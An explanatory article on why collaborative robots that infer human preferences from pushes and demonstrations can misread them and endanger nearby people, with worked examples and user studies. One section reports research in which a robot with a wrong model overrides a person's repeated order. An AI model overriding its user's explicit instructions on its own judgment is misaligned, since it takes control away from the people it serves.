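# Why robots that misread human preferences can be unsafe to work beside

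## How robots that work near people infer what those people want

A collaborative robot, or cobot, works within reach of people with no fence in between. Most factory robots still work behind fences. A conventional welding arm runs a fixed program at speed inside a cage that keeps people out while the arm is moving. Without a cage, the protection has to come from light construction and rounded edges, built-in limits on speed and force, or sensors and software that slow the arm when somebody comes close. J. Edward Colgate and Michael Peshkin, engineers at Northwestern University, invented the cobot in 1996. Their first machines had no motive power; the worker pushed the load and the cobot steered it. Later models move under their own power, so it matters how their software chooses the movements.

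Here, the everyday term "collaborative robot" covers any robot that shares a room, a task or physical contact with someone. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the International Organization for Standardization's standard for factory robots, does not use the term, because only an application (the arm plus its tool, its workpiece and its task) can be collaborative. For example, an arm that moves boxes of paper tissues poses a different risk from one that moves hot metal bolts. The everyday term also includes kitchen arms, feeding robots and wearable robots, which ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), a draft standard, describes as attached to the user and supplying an assistive force. The factory standard does not cover most of these, since it excludes household products, healthcare and aids for disabled people.

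*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), a release from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, puts the world's stock of industrial robots at 5 million in 2025. That total includes both caged and uncaged robots. Even without a cage, a person and a robot arm usually share the space but work independently or take turns, and they seldom handle the same part at the same time.

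When a robot arm works outside a cage, it matters how near people like it to come. A preference is a person's ranking of the possible ways a task could go, including how close, fast or forceful the robot may be. Designers have trouble writing these rankings down in advance, partly because people disagree. *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (Bobu and Peng, 2022) gives the example of one person who wants coffee as quickly as possible and doesn't mind a mess, and another who cares most about not spilling. No single factory setting suits both. The designer of a household robot may also not know how a given owner wants it to treat their belongings, as *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) points out. So designers tend to supply a list of things people might care about, and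 the robot infers from each person's behaviour how much each one matters to them.

### Once round the loop

A robot arm is carrying a mug of coffee from the top of a cabinet down to a table while someone sits nearby. It tilts the mug too far, or carries it higher above the table than the person likes, so the person pushes the arm. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) use this example to ask how the robot should respond.

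Robots traditionally respond to a push by yielding, then returning to their planned path when the person lets go. Under impedance control, the most common scheme for robots that people touch, the arm behaves like a spring and damper centred on that path. This is gentle, but the person has to push again every time the arm returns to the wrong movement. Losey and colleagues instead treat the push as information about the robot's objective. The person intervened because the movement was wrong, which suggests that the objective behind it was wrong too.

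When the person pushes the arm, the robot measures the force. Its software infers which preferences would make that push sensible and revises its estimate of what the person cares about. The planner, the software that chooses the robot's movements by scoring them, then computes a new path for the rest of the task. The arm follows that path, and the person either pushes again or lets it continue. The robot adjusts during the task, whereas many earlier methods changed its behavior only on the next attempt. Losey and colleagues tested this approach in two user studies with a seven-jointed arm that started with a wrong objective. Participants managed to teach it the task by pushing, and they preferred it to a robot that did not learn.

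A robot that learns the preference behind a correction, instead of storing only the corrected path, can apply that preference elsewhere. If someone pushes its arm closer to one table, it will also move closer to a second table that nobody has mentioned. But if it misreads the push, it will apply the misreading in places where the person never touched it.

### What counts as evidence

A push is one kind of correction, meaning an intervention that changes what the robot is doing during the task. Roboticists have mostly worked with physical corrections, in which the person moves the robot's arm. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) adds corrections in which the person moves an object in the scene instead.

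In a demonstration, a person gives the robot a full example of the task, such as by taking hold of its arm and moving a cup across the table the way they would like it carried. A comparison takes less effort, because the robot shows two ways of bringing the cup and the person picks one. People can also tell the robot what they want, for example "keep that away from my laptop". *Pack It My Way* (2026), which concerns robots that pack things to a person's taste, describes language as the more accessible channel and cites earlier systems that accept spoken corrections while a robot arm is working.

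Robots can learn what people want from comparisons, demonstrations, pushes and sentences. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that all four can be treated as choices from a set of options. The robot assumes that the person picked roughly the best option available by their own standards. To use this approach, a designer has to specify what the options were and what robot behaviour each one stands for. In a comparison, the options are the two paths shown. In a demonstration, they are all the paths the person could have shown. For a push, they are all the pushes the person could have given, and the software translates each into a smooth bend in the planned path. The robot scores movements, not words, so the software maps a sentence to the movements that would comply with it.

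A robot can infer what people want from many kinds of behavior by comparing what they did with what they could have done. If someone hits the off switch when they could have done nothing, the robot can infer that they preferred stopping it to letting it continue. Even a row of shoes lined up by the front door is evidence of what people want, since somebody took the trouble to line them up.

Jeon and colleagues also say the weak point is that the designer has to assume what options the person had, because the robot observes them only in comparisons. If a frail person gives the arm a small push because they can't push harder, a robot that assumes they could have will conclude that they wanted only a small change.

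### Features, weights and the value of a choice

To turn a push into an estimate, the robot needs a way of writing preferences as numbers. The usual one starts with features, which are measurable aspects of behaviour that the robot can take into account: distance to the person, say, or the tilt of a cup. Each feature has a weight, a number that says how much it counts. The reward function is the robot's numerical score for behaviour, and in its standard form it is a weighted sum:

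R = θ · φ

Here φ (phi) is the list of feature values, θ (theta) is the list of weights, and the dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. For a whole movement, the robot first sums each feature along the path. Some researchers instead use a cost function, which is the same function with the sign reversed. The robot can compute φ for any path it considers, but it isn't given θ. In this framework, inferring preferences means estimating θ.

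In an invented example, a robot arm can carry a mug past a seated person by a wide path or a short one. The robot rates each path from 0 to 1 on two features, clearance from the person and speed. A cautious person has weights of 3 for clearance and 2 for speed, while a hurried person has weights of 1 and 4.

| Path | Clearance | Speed | Score for the cautious person | Score for the hurried person |
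|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0.8 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Short | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 3.4 |

Both cases use the same features, but the different weights reverse the ranking. A robot that mistakes a cautious person for a hurried one will move the mug past them at a clearance of 0.2 instead of 0.8, and will score that motion as good.

Engineers can write the features by hand, the robot can learn them from data, or a large language model can propose them from a description of the task, according to Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*. Some newer systems, called vision-language-action models, are neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction in words directly into robot movements, without scoring named features.

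That leaves the step from behaviour to weights. People are inconsistent, so the robot can't assume that they always pick the highest-scoring option. The common assumption is the noisily rational model, also called the Boltzmann model, in which people choose better options more often:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × value)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so an option's probability is its value of the expression divided by the sum of the values for all the options. The confidence parameter, β (beta), sets how closely the robot expects a person's behaviour to follow its model. When β is zero, the model predicts that the person chooses at random, and as β grows towards infinity, it predicts that the person always chooses the best option.

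Suppose the robot asks the cautious person to choose between the two paths. The wide path is worth 3.2 to them and the short one 2.2. With β at 0.1, the model gives the wide path a probability of exp(0.32) / (exp(0.32) + exp(0.22)), or about 52 per cent. With β at 5, the probability rises to more than 99 per cent.

The robot runs this calculation in reverse to infer the person's preference from their choice. Suppose it starts out thinking the person is equally likely to be cautious or hurried, then sees them choose the wide path. Using Bayes' rule, it multiplies each starting probability of one half by how likely that choice would have been, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. With β at 0.1, the robot ends up about 52 per cent sure that the person is cautious, barely more than before. With β at 5, it is more than 99 per cent sure after one choice, even if that choice was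 a slip and the person is actually hurried.

Researchers use this formula partly because psychologists and economists have long used it to describe human choice. Jeon and colleagues also derive it from the assumption that a person settles for an option that is good enough. Of all the ways to model how such a person chooses, the formula assumes the least beyond that. The more slack the person allows themselves, the lower β is. But β can also be low when the person chooses carefully, because, as Bobu and colleagues observe, sensible behaviour will look close to random to a robot whose features leave out what the person cares about. They therefore have the robot estimate β along with the weights, as a measure of how far it should trust its own interpretation.

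### What a person wants and what a person will do next

A robot near people also has to infer where they are going, and it can often use the same mathematics to infer what they want. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a quadcopter, a small four-rotor drone, navigating around a person. The drone needed to predict where the person was going, but it didn't need to know how that person would like it to fly. It made its predictions by assuming that the person moved more or less rationally under its model.

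Bobu and colleagues distinguish predicting where a person is going from learning what the person wants the robot to do. A pedestrian and a robot have separate bodies and separate objectives, and the robot has to infer which of several places the pedestrian is heading for. Someone who pushes a robot arm is acting on the same machine as the robot's motors, and the robot has to infer what its own objective should be. Some cases fall in between. In shared control, the person's commands and the robot's assistance jointly determine the movement, and the robot may try to infer which object the person is steering towards. This is something the person wants, but it is simple enough to be described by a position in space.

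The two inferences can fail separately. If the seated person reaches for a biscuit just as the mug goes by, a robot that has learned their preferences correctly but predicts that the hand will stay still may carry hot coffee into it. Another robot may predict the hand's movement perfectly and still pass close because it has wrongly concluded that this person likes the short path. The two estimates also interact because the planner uses both. A wider clearance leaves more room for error in predicting where the hand will go.

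### What safety means here

Safety here means freedom from bodily harm. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, uses a broader definition. It defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and risk as a combination of how probable harm is and how severe. Its "harm" includes damage to property and the environment as well as injury. It also warns that the public tends to hear "safe" as protection from every hazard, which no product offers. That caution applies to the narrower definition too, because some risk of injury always remains and safety is a matter of degree. Property damage is a separate matter, though it can have the same cause as injury. A robot that gives too little weight to keeping a cup level may ruin a keyboard or scald somebody's lap.

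*Safe Spot* (2024), a study of four-legged robots, notes that people may feel unsafe even when there is no physical risk, depending on such things as how familiar and predictable the robot is. *Integrating Perceptions* (Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi, 2025) measured how safe 61 participants felt during a mock medical evacuation. A mobile robot carried 31 of them as casualties while the other 30 stood by and watched, and everyone rated how safe they felt after each trial. The researchers then fitted a personal parameter to the ratings, so that the same distance and speed could count as comfortable for one person and alarming for another. Those who played casualties felt less safe as the trials were repeated, although the robot followed the same route.

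Such feelings are often why people prefer to keep their distance from a robot, and they affect whether people will accept one at all, but they are different from injury. A robot that passes thirty centimetres from someone who would have preferred sixty has misread that preference without hurting anyone, though it could hit the person if they leaned forward.

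## How a wrong inference becomes a physical hazard

A misread preference injures someone only if several things go wrong together. The Intent Lab, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, puts the worry strongly: robots that blindly trust their models of people confidently plan unsafe behaviour around them. In its household example, someone pushes a robot arm to bring a coffee mug closer to the table. The arm learns to carry the mug at an angle instead, and the coffee spills. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

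1. The robot acts on its estimate of what the person wants.
2. That estimate can be wrong without the robot registering the error.
3. Near people, a different movement can mean an injury.
4. The person and the physical safeguards do not catch every case.

All four premises have to hold in the same task. A robot vacuum cleaner that misjudges how its owner likes the carpet cleaned may meet the first two but hurts nobody. Each premise also needs its own kind of evidence, since an experiment on misjudged weights doesn't show whether a robot can cause burns.

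### Two paths for a cup of coffee

In this invented example, a robot has to carry hot coffee past a seated person. Path A is 1.0 metre long and passes 0.15 metres from the person. Path B is 1.4 metres long and stays 0.6 metres away. The robot takes whichever path has the lower cost:

cost = length + w × max(0, 0.6 − distance)

Here w is the weight on clearance. The clearance penalty drops to zero once the robot is at least 0.6 metres away, so path B's total penalty is 1.4 whatever the weight. Path A falls 0.45 metres short of that clearance, so its total penalty is 1.0 + 0.45w.

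| Weight on clearance (w) | Cost of path A | Cost of path B | Path the robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the person's true weight) | 1.9 | 1.4 | B |
| 0.9 | 1.405 | 1.4 | B |
| 0.88 | 1.396 | 1.4 | A |
| 0.5 (the robot's estimate) | 1.225 | 1.4 | A |

This person wants the robot to go round them, but the robot has inferred a weight of 0.5, so it takes the short path and carries the coffee past, 15 centimetres from them.

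The robot's choice changes at a weight of about 0.89, where 1.0 + 0.45w equals 1.4. If it had inferred 0.9 instead of the true value of 2, it would still have taken path B, even though its estimate was less than half the true value. But if someone else's true weight is 0.9, inferring 0.88, an error of about 2 per cent, brings the coffee 45 centimetres closer.

Planners for real tasks can behave in the same way. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) drew 3,000 random sets of weights for a simulated self-driving car near another vehicle. Many different weights led to the same driving, so the errors in the paths fell into a few clusters even though the errors in the weights were spread evenly. Wilde and colleagues therefore prefer to judge a robot by its path, dividing the path's cost under the person's true weights by the cost of the best path and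 subtracting one. For the person with a weight of 2, path A scores 1.9/1.4 − 1, or about 0.36, which means it is about 36 per cent worse than the best path.

That figure measures how badly the robot has served the person, not how much danger they are in. The person whose true weight is 0.9 would hardly mind the difference between the paths, since path A is less than half a per cent worse than path B, but the hot coffee passes just as close to them.

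The threshold also depends on the room. If path B were only 1.1 metres long, the choice would flip at a weight of 0.22, and a robot with the wrong estimate of 0.5 would go round anyway. It could pass every test in that kitchen and then come too close in the next one. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) could not put a limit on how badly a robot might perform unless they knew where it would work, because some environments amplify even a small disagreement between the learned and true reward functions.

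### Evidence for the four premises

Researchers can check whether a robot acts on its estimate by changing the estimate, keeping the task fixed and seeing whether the movement changes. A planner that scores paths acts on its estimate by design, although the threshold means that some changes will have no visible effect. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) showed the effect on a real arm carrying a knife past a cat and a stove. When the demonstrations gave too little information about the cat, a standard learning method chose paths that took the knife substantially closer to it, and the arm executed them. Vision-language-action models are harder to examine because they have no separate weight to adjust, so researchers have to vary what the person asks for or shows and compare the resulting movements.

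To show that an estimate can be wrong without anyone noticing, somebody has to know the person's real preference independently and check how sure the robot was, because an unsure robot can hedge. Suppose the coffee robot considers only two possibilities, a cautious person with a weight of 2 and a relaxed one with a weight of 0.5. Its expected cost depends on the probability-weighted average of the two weights. It goes round if it thinks the person is more than about 26 per cent likely to be cautious. A robot that is 90 per cent sure the person is relaxed takes the short path despite its remaining doubt.

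The robot may also have no evidence that its inference is wrong. Merker and colleagues explain that someone who concentrates on keeping a cup upright may let its distance from a laptop vary, and the demonstrations look the same as those of someone who doesn't care about the laptop. Common methods treat that variation as indifference and give the distance a low weight, which fits everything the robot has observed.

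Spilled coffee can burn a person, depending on its temperature and how much is spilled. Hot drinks are often served at 71 to 85 °C, according to *Impact of Very Hot Drink Consumption Habits, Age, and Sex, on Taste*. *Water Temperature From Hot Water Outlets in a Major Public Hospital* cites a 1947 finding by Moritz and Henriques that water at 60 °C can give an adult a second-degree burn in three seconds and a third-degree burn in five. A splash is less severe than steady exposure because clothing cools the liquid a little. In *Modeling Skin Injury from Hot Spills on Clothing*, Log (2017) calculated that a spill just large enough to wet the fabric over someone's lap must be at about 80 to 85 °C to cause a superficial partial-thickness burn. Larger spills do more damage at lower temperatures because the wet cloth holds the heat against the skin.

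On 14 November 2026, a boy in a restaurant in Pocheon, South Korea, glanced behind him as he walked and collided with a serving robot. Hot short-rib soup spilled onto his arm and gave him second-degree burns, according to The Korea Daily's *Serving Robot Accident* (2026). His guardian argued that the robot should have had covers or guards against spills and carried hot dishes lower down. Nothing in the account suggests that the robot misread a preference, so the case supports only the physical step of the argument, that a robot moving hot food near people can burn one of them.

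The last premise holds only if the safeguards fail on the same occasions as the inference. Path A would pass a collision check because the robot touches nobody. *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (2026) makes the same point with a robot that carries a cup of water over a laptop without hitting anything. A limit on contact force wouldn't help with a tilted mug either, since coffee can spill without contact.

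Safeguards that predict and avoid trouble can also fail. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) lists several ways this happens: sensors lose track of the person, predictions of human movement turn out wrong, the model doesn't match reality, feedback arrives late, or the software can't find a safe movement in time. Some of these problems would also mislead the planner, and a safeguard adds little protection if it relies on the same wrong prediction of where a hand will be. The person could catch the error independently, but they may be looking at a book when the mug comes past.

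### Other faults that look the same

The robot could carry the coffee past the person at 15 centimetres even with the correct weight. If a faulty camera places the person half a metre further from path A than they are, the robot calculates a clearance of 0.65 metres and a total penalty of 1.0 for path A, so it takes that path even with the correct weight of 2. The robot could also choose path B and still pass too close because a worn joint lets the arm swing wide. A better camera or a new joint would fix these faults but would not correct a wrong weight.

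Disobedience is different again, because the software correctly interprets the person's "go round me" but the robot takes path A anyway. Designers may want some disobedience. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) proved in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that when people give imperfect orders, a robot acting on inferred preferences can do better than one that follows every order, provided its model of the person is right.

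When the robot's model is wrong, misreading a preference can lead it to disobey. Suppose the person orders the robot to take path C, which is 2.0 metres long and also 0.6 metres away, because that path keeps the coffee off a white rug. No value of w makes the model rank C above B, so a robot that always takes the top-ranked path will override the order, however many times the person repeats it. Milli and colleagues found that, in general, robots whose models leave out something people care about obey less than they should.

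Existing classifications separate these causes to different degrees. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014) has separate headings for hazards from "incorrect autonomous decisions and actions", poor durability, and navigation errors. A misread preference fits best under the first. The standard's replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, extends to commercial robots, and its final draft is in the approval phase. By contrast, *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reviews one scheme that groups misinterpreted commands with navigation faults as performance errors.

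*RFM-HRI* (2026), a dataset of failures by medical robots, separates faults inside the system from errors that the user experiences even though the hardware and software may be working correctly. A robot that gives a preference the wrong weight can still be in working order. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, use the term "action misalignment" for movements that violate a person's preferences although the plan looks right. Their example is a robot that picks up a bag of chips, as planned, but crushes them with its grip.

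After an accident, investigators may struggle to tell what caused it. The People's Daily journalist 方 (2026), in *孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？* ("A child running in a restaurant is knocked down by a delivery robot: who is responsible?"), points out that footage of an injury cannot settle whether a machine failed to detect the person, received a wrong command or was operating in unsuitable conditions. Manufacturers hold logs that might settle the question. Sometimes the cause is clear, as when a robot hit a glass panel at a Shenzhen trade fair in 2016 and the fragments cut a visitor's ankle. The organisers reported that an exhibitor had pressed the forward key instead of reverse.

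Accident statistics can also miss misread preferences. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* traced the causes of 369 robot accidents that injured operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, all but 14 of them in manufacturing. It used details such as the type of accident, the injured body part and the work procedure, which would not reveal a planner's estimate of what the operator wanted. The absence of misread preferences from such records is therefore weak evidence about whether they contribute to accidents.

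### Harmless errors and dangerous wishes

Most misreadings only annoy people. In one experiment in *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020), a person and a robot stacked cups together. The robot predicted that its partner would go for the best-scoring tower, which was unstable, but people preferred a stable one, so the robot reached for the wrong cup and got in the way. It interfered more and made the work slower than a robot that allowed for people's caution about risk. Many misreadings would fall below the lowest score on the severity scale in *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration*, where a contact that merely startles the worker scores 1 and light burns and deep cuts start at 5.

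This objection is right about the typical case, so not every misread preference counts as a safety failure. But the argument needs only some errors to be dangerous. Unlike a random slip, an error caused by a wrong weight is one the robot will repeat. If the coffee robot makes ten trips a day, it takes the short path 3,650 times a year unless something changes the estimate. Most of those trips will cause irritation at worst, but the person has to avoid leaning forward at the wrong moment on all of them.

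The direction of the error also matters. If the robot mistakes a relaxed person for a cautious one, it carries the coffee an extra 40 centimetres and burns nobody. Designers could therefore make robots assume a person is cautious when the person's preference is unclear. This works only up to a point. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* notes that robots that only ever avoid contact may stop or back away so often that people can't work with them.

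An objection that is harder to answer is that a robot can read a preference correctly and still be unsafe. Suppose a worker wants the arm to move faster to finish the shift early. The robot infers this accurately and doubles the arm's speed, which quadruples its kinetic energy and endangers a colleague at the same bench who never asked for the change. Likewise, if a person's true weight on clearance is 0.5, a robot that infers it correctly will still carry hot coffee 15 centimetres from them.

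Better inference alone cannot make a robot safe. Designers also need limits that no preference can override, such as caps on speed and force near people. But the same limits will not protect everyone equally well. A person may want 60 centimetres of clearance because they have a tremor or poor eyesight. That preference may be the robot's only evidence that the person is at greater risk, so if the robot misreads it, it misses the risk too.

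### Conditions that make an error dangerous

The danger of a misread preference depends on the task, and five conditions increase it. One is closeness or contact. If the seated person leans towards the robot at half a metre per second, they reach path A in 0.3 seconds and path B in 1.2, so the longer path gives the person and the robot four times as long to react. A robot that dresses or feeds someone has to touch them, so there is no distance between them to provide that time. If it misjudges how hard or fast they want it to move, it applies the wrong force or speed directly to their body.

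To cause harm, the robot also needs enough energy or a hazardous object. A heavy arm gets that energy from its speed and mass. A slow, light arm can do as much damage with a knife or a bowl of hot soup. If the mug held cold water, path A could at worst wet someone's sleeve.

Variation between people makes a wrong inference more likely, since no factory setting suits everyone. Li (2025) notes in *Personalizing Robot Assistance under Uncertainty about the Human* that when a robot dresses people, some prefer slow movements because these feel safer, while others want to get it over with. Someone who moves their arm a lot during dressing may want more control or may be in a hurry, and with a new user the robot has little history to help it tell which. People's bodies also differ in how much they can take. Hot water, for example, burns children faster than adults.

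An error is more dangerous when the person has little chance to correct it, such as when their hands are full or the movement is over before they can react. A stop button helps with a fixed industrial arm, because cutting the power halts it. But a humanoid robot needs power to balance and would collapse without it, possibly onto someone, as Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* explains. Engineers can have it return to a neutral standing position first, but that can also be risky if people surround the robot or it is holding something, and both are true of a humanoid holding a full mug beside a seated person.

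Finally, some harm is irreversible. After a push, a robot that learns from corrections can give clearance more weight and take path B with the next cup. That is enough when the mistake was only annoying, but it does not help the boy in Pocheon, whose doctors reportedly want to monitor his burn for a year, or a worker who has lost a finger. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* cites US workplace-safety data indicating that amputations and other severe finger injuries are common in accidents with stationary robots. Where such harm is possible, the robot cannot rely on learning from its mistakes, and its movements have to be safe even while its estimate of people's preferences is wrong.

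## When the person cares about something the robot cannot represent

The coffee robot with the wrong weight on clearance can still recover. If the person pushes the arm away a few times, the weight rises past 0.89 and the robot starts to take path B. But if the designer never listed clearance as a feature, the robot scores paths by length alone. It takes path A every time, and pushing the arm cannot teach it to go round because it has no weight on clearance to adjust. This is misspecification, a mismatch between the robot's assumptions and reality that no choice of weights can fix.

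When a person pushes a robot to correct something it cannot represent, the robot usually learns something else, which leaves the person less sure what to expect than if it had learned nothing. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a woman who pushes a robot arm because she wants it further from her body. The robot has a feature for distance from the table but none for distance from people. Her push also lowers the arm, so the robot infers that she wants it closer to the table. It moves lower for the rest of the task and keeps no more distance from her than before.

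### Why doubt about the weights does not help

A robot that keeps probabilities over many possible sets of weights can still have this problem. It can hedge among those sets, as the coffee robot did when it went round a person who was only somewhat likely to be cautious, but it cannot hedge against a possibility it doesn't have. Bayes' rule makes the probabilities of the sets add up to one, however badly they all fit the person's behavior.

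Suppose the only feature a robot can represent is height above the table, and it starts by treating three kinds of people as equally likely. Someone twists the gripper to bring a tilted cup upright, and the hand drops slightly in the process. None of the three kinds of people would be likely to push like that. The invented figures below show what the robot concludes anyway.

| What the person might want | Probability of this push if so | Robot's belief afterwards |
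|---|---|---|
| Cup carried low | 0.020 | 80% |
| Cup carried high | 0.001 | 4% |
| No preference about height | 0.004 | 16% |

The robot is now 80 per cent sure of something false. It would be just as sure if every number in the middle column were a thousand times smaller, since only their ratios matter. The calculation only ranks the hypotheses against each other, so it can't show whether any of them is good. Bobu and colleagues made this the central argument of their 2020 paper, which extended the 2018 work from pushes to full demonstrations. They also point out that learned models, like features written by hand, can fail to capture someone's reasons.

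### How the false lesson gets in

The upright cup is one of their own examples. The standard rule compares the feature totals of the planned path with those of the path as bent by the push, and changes the weights according to the difference:

θ′ = θ − α(Φ_corrected − Φ_planned)

Here θ′ is the new list of weights, the two Φ terms are those feature totals, and α sets how far a single push moves the weights. The minus sign is there because these are weights in a cost function. If the push lowers the cup, the robot raises the cost of height and so favors lower paths.

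If α = 1 and straightening the cup accidentally reduces the height total by 0.2, the weight on height rises by 0.2. The robot replans and carries the cup lower but still holds it at the wrong angle, so the person pushes again and causes another accidental change in height. In the example Bobu and colleagues plot, the robot learned a height preference the person never had, and its path oscillated. People who push a jointed arm tend to change several features at once, even when they are thinking about only one.

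The remedy in both papers is to learn less from a push that the robot can't make sense of:

θ′ = θ − αp(Φ_corrected − Φ_planned)

The new term, p, is the probability that some set of weights explains the correction. When p is 1 this is the standard rule, and when p is 0 the weights don't change. If p is held at 0.1, the accidental change of 0.2 in the weight on height shrinks to 0.02. (In the full method p depends partly on the new weights, so the software has to find both together by numerical search.) The discount slows false learning but doesn't stop it, since ten identical pushes at p = 0.1 would move the weight as far as one push under the standard rule.

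### Telling a strange push from a sensible one

The robot gets p from the effort behind the push. Bobu and colleagues assume that people first decide what they want to change and then push no harder than they need to. A push that takes far more effort than its visible effect required was probably meant to achieve something else. They turn this into an estimate of the confidence parameter:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

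The person's actual push is u, and u* is the smallest push that would have produced the same change in the robot's features. The double bars mean the size of a push. k is the number of directions in which a push can act, and λ is how much people are assumed to dislike effort.

Suppose pushes act in two directions, down and sideways, so k = 2, and set λ = 1. Only the downward part changes the height. One person pushes 1 unit down and 0.2 sideways, so the squared size of the push is 1.04. The smallest push with the same effect on height is 1 unit straight down, which has a squared size of 1, so β̂ = 2 / (2 × 0.04) = 25. Another person pushes 1 unit down and 3 sideways. The squared size is now 10, the smallest equivalent push is the same, and β̂ = 2 / (2 × 9), or about 0.11. Under the standard rule, the robot would learn the same thing about height from both pushes. The low β̂ for the second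 push suggests that the person cared about something other than height.

A figure such as 0.11 means little on its own because it depends on the chosen λ, so it has to be compared with figures from pushes whose purpose is known. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to push a seven-jointed arm while it carried a cup, and told them to change its distance from the table, its distance from them, or the angle of the cup. The arm did not learn during these trials. Afterwards the researchers calculated β̂ as if the robot could represent some of these features and not others. β̂ was significantly higher when the robot could represent the feature the person had been told to change (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). F compares the variation between conditions with the variation within them, and this p, unlike the one in the update rule, is the probability of so large a difference arising by chance. When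 the robot lacked that feature, β̂ was usually close to zero, but the pushes still noticeably shifted the features it did have, so a robot that learned from those shifts could draw false conclusions about what the person wanted.

The method needs calibration. One setting describes how closely unexplained pushes should cluster around the planned path's features. If engineers set it far too high or far too low, the scaled rule turns back into the standard one. Bobu and colleagues had no automatic way to choose this setting.

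### What happened when the arm could learn

Their user study compared the two rules, again with 12 participants, aged 18 to 30 and mostly with technical backgrounds. The arm took a cup from the participant and put it on a table. It carried the cup too high in two tasks and at the wrong angle in the other two. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Every participant used both rules, in random order and without being told how they worked. They saw the faulty path and then the path they were supposed to teach, practised once, and did two recorded rounds. When the feature was missing, they were also told to correct any new faults.

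The researchers measured regret, the gap between the features of the desired path and those of the path the arm followed. They also measured the total distance the weights travelled during learning, since weights that move back and forth suggest the robot is unlearning what it has learned.

| Measure | Overall effect of the rule | When the robot had the feature | When the feature was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
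| Regret | F(1,187) = 7.8, p = 0.0058 | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower with the scaled rule (p = 0.001) |
| Distance the weights travelled | F(1,187) = 76.43, p < 0.0001 | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) | Lower with the scaled rule (p = 0.0025) |

For both measures, the benefit depended significantly on whether the feature was missing (p = 0.0101 for regret and p < 0.0001 for the weights). In a questionnaire, participants reported less unintended learning, such as having to undo their own corrections, with the scaled rule (F = 9.15, p = 0.0046). They did not rate the two rules differently on whether the robot finished the task as they wanted or understood what they were asking for.

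This is good evidence that a robot using the standard rule learns incorrect preferences from real people's pushes, and that one using the scaled rule learns fewer of them. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the researchers assigned the preferences, the group was small, and nobody measured how close the arm came to anyone.

The scaled rule did not teach the robot to hold the cup upright. The robot had no feature for the cup's angle, so the best it could do was leave the height unchanged. *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input* (Bobu, 2020) suggests that a robot with low confidence could stop and ask where a misunderstanding could be critical, ignore the input when it already knows the task, or keep learning in proportion to its confidence. The experiments tested the last option.

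The choice between these matters a great deal for someone within reach of the arm. Bobu and colleagues say that a robot assisting a person at close quarters may reasonably dismiss a correction it can't explain and carry on with its task. That is fine if the original movement was safe. But the woman who pushed the arm away from her body was objecting to that movement, and a robot that dismisses her push will bring the arm back to where it was. When someone that close gives a push the robot can't explain, that seems a better reason to slow down or stop than to continue.

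### The laptop next to the person

Confidence does not always drop when a feature is missing, although everything above assumes it does. The clearest case comes from the demonstration study in the 2020 paper, in which a separate group of 12 people took hold of the robot's arm and guided a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf, across a laptop, to just above a table. The robot's three features were efficiency of movement, distance from the table, and distance from the laptop. It considered 19 combinations of weights and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100.

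When the researchers asked people to keep the coffee away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations were each enough for the robot to infer the right rule with high confidence. When they asked people to keep the coffee away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, the robot assigned almost equal probability to all the weights and settled on the lowest values of β. Pooling the 12 demonstrations made it even less confident, so up to this point the method worked as intended.

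The researchers then changed the person's starting position and asked again for demonstrations that avoided the body. Some of the paths now avoided both the person and the laptop. From one of these, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared only about the laptop. Other participants took a short path that avoided their body and ignored the laptop, and from one of those the robot correctly inferred that it could not interpret the demonstration. Given all 12 demonstrations together, it still favored the explanation that people were protecting the laptop, though with less confidence than when they really had been.

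The confidence estimate can't detect this error, because β measures how well the best available explanation fits, and here a wrong explanation fits well. The same can happen with a push. If the laptop is right beside you, pushing the arm away from yourself also pushes it efficiently away from the laptop. The actual push is then close to the smallest equivalent one, so β̂ is high.

The danger appears when the scene changes. For example, a robot might learn to carry coffee 60 centimetres from a laptop, and so also keep about 60 centimetres from the person sitting at it. If the person then puts the laptop in a bag, every path scores the same on the laptop feature, and the robot, still highly confident, takes the short one past their shoulder. If they instead move the laptop to the far end of the table, the robot might even swing towards them to avoid the laptop.

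Bobu and Peng call this feature confusion and consider it a more fundamental difficulty than distinguishing a missing feature from ordinary human sloppiness. A richer model doesn't obviously help. Giving the robot more features makes it less likely that the right one is missing, but it also makes it more likely that a wrong one will fit a given demonstration by accident, so a missing feature is harder to detect. If a neural network replaces the features, accidental fits become more likely as the network becomes more flexible.

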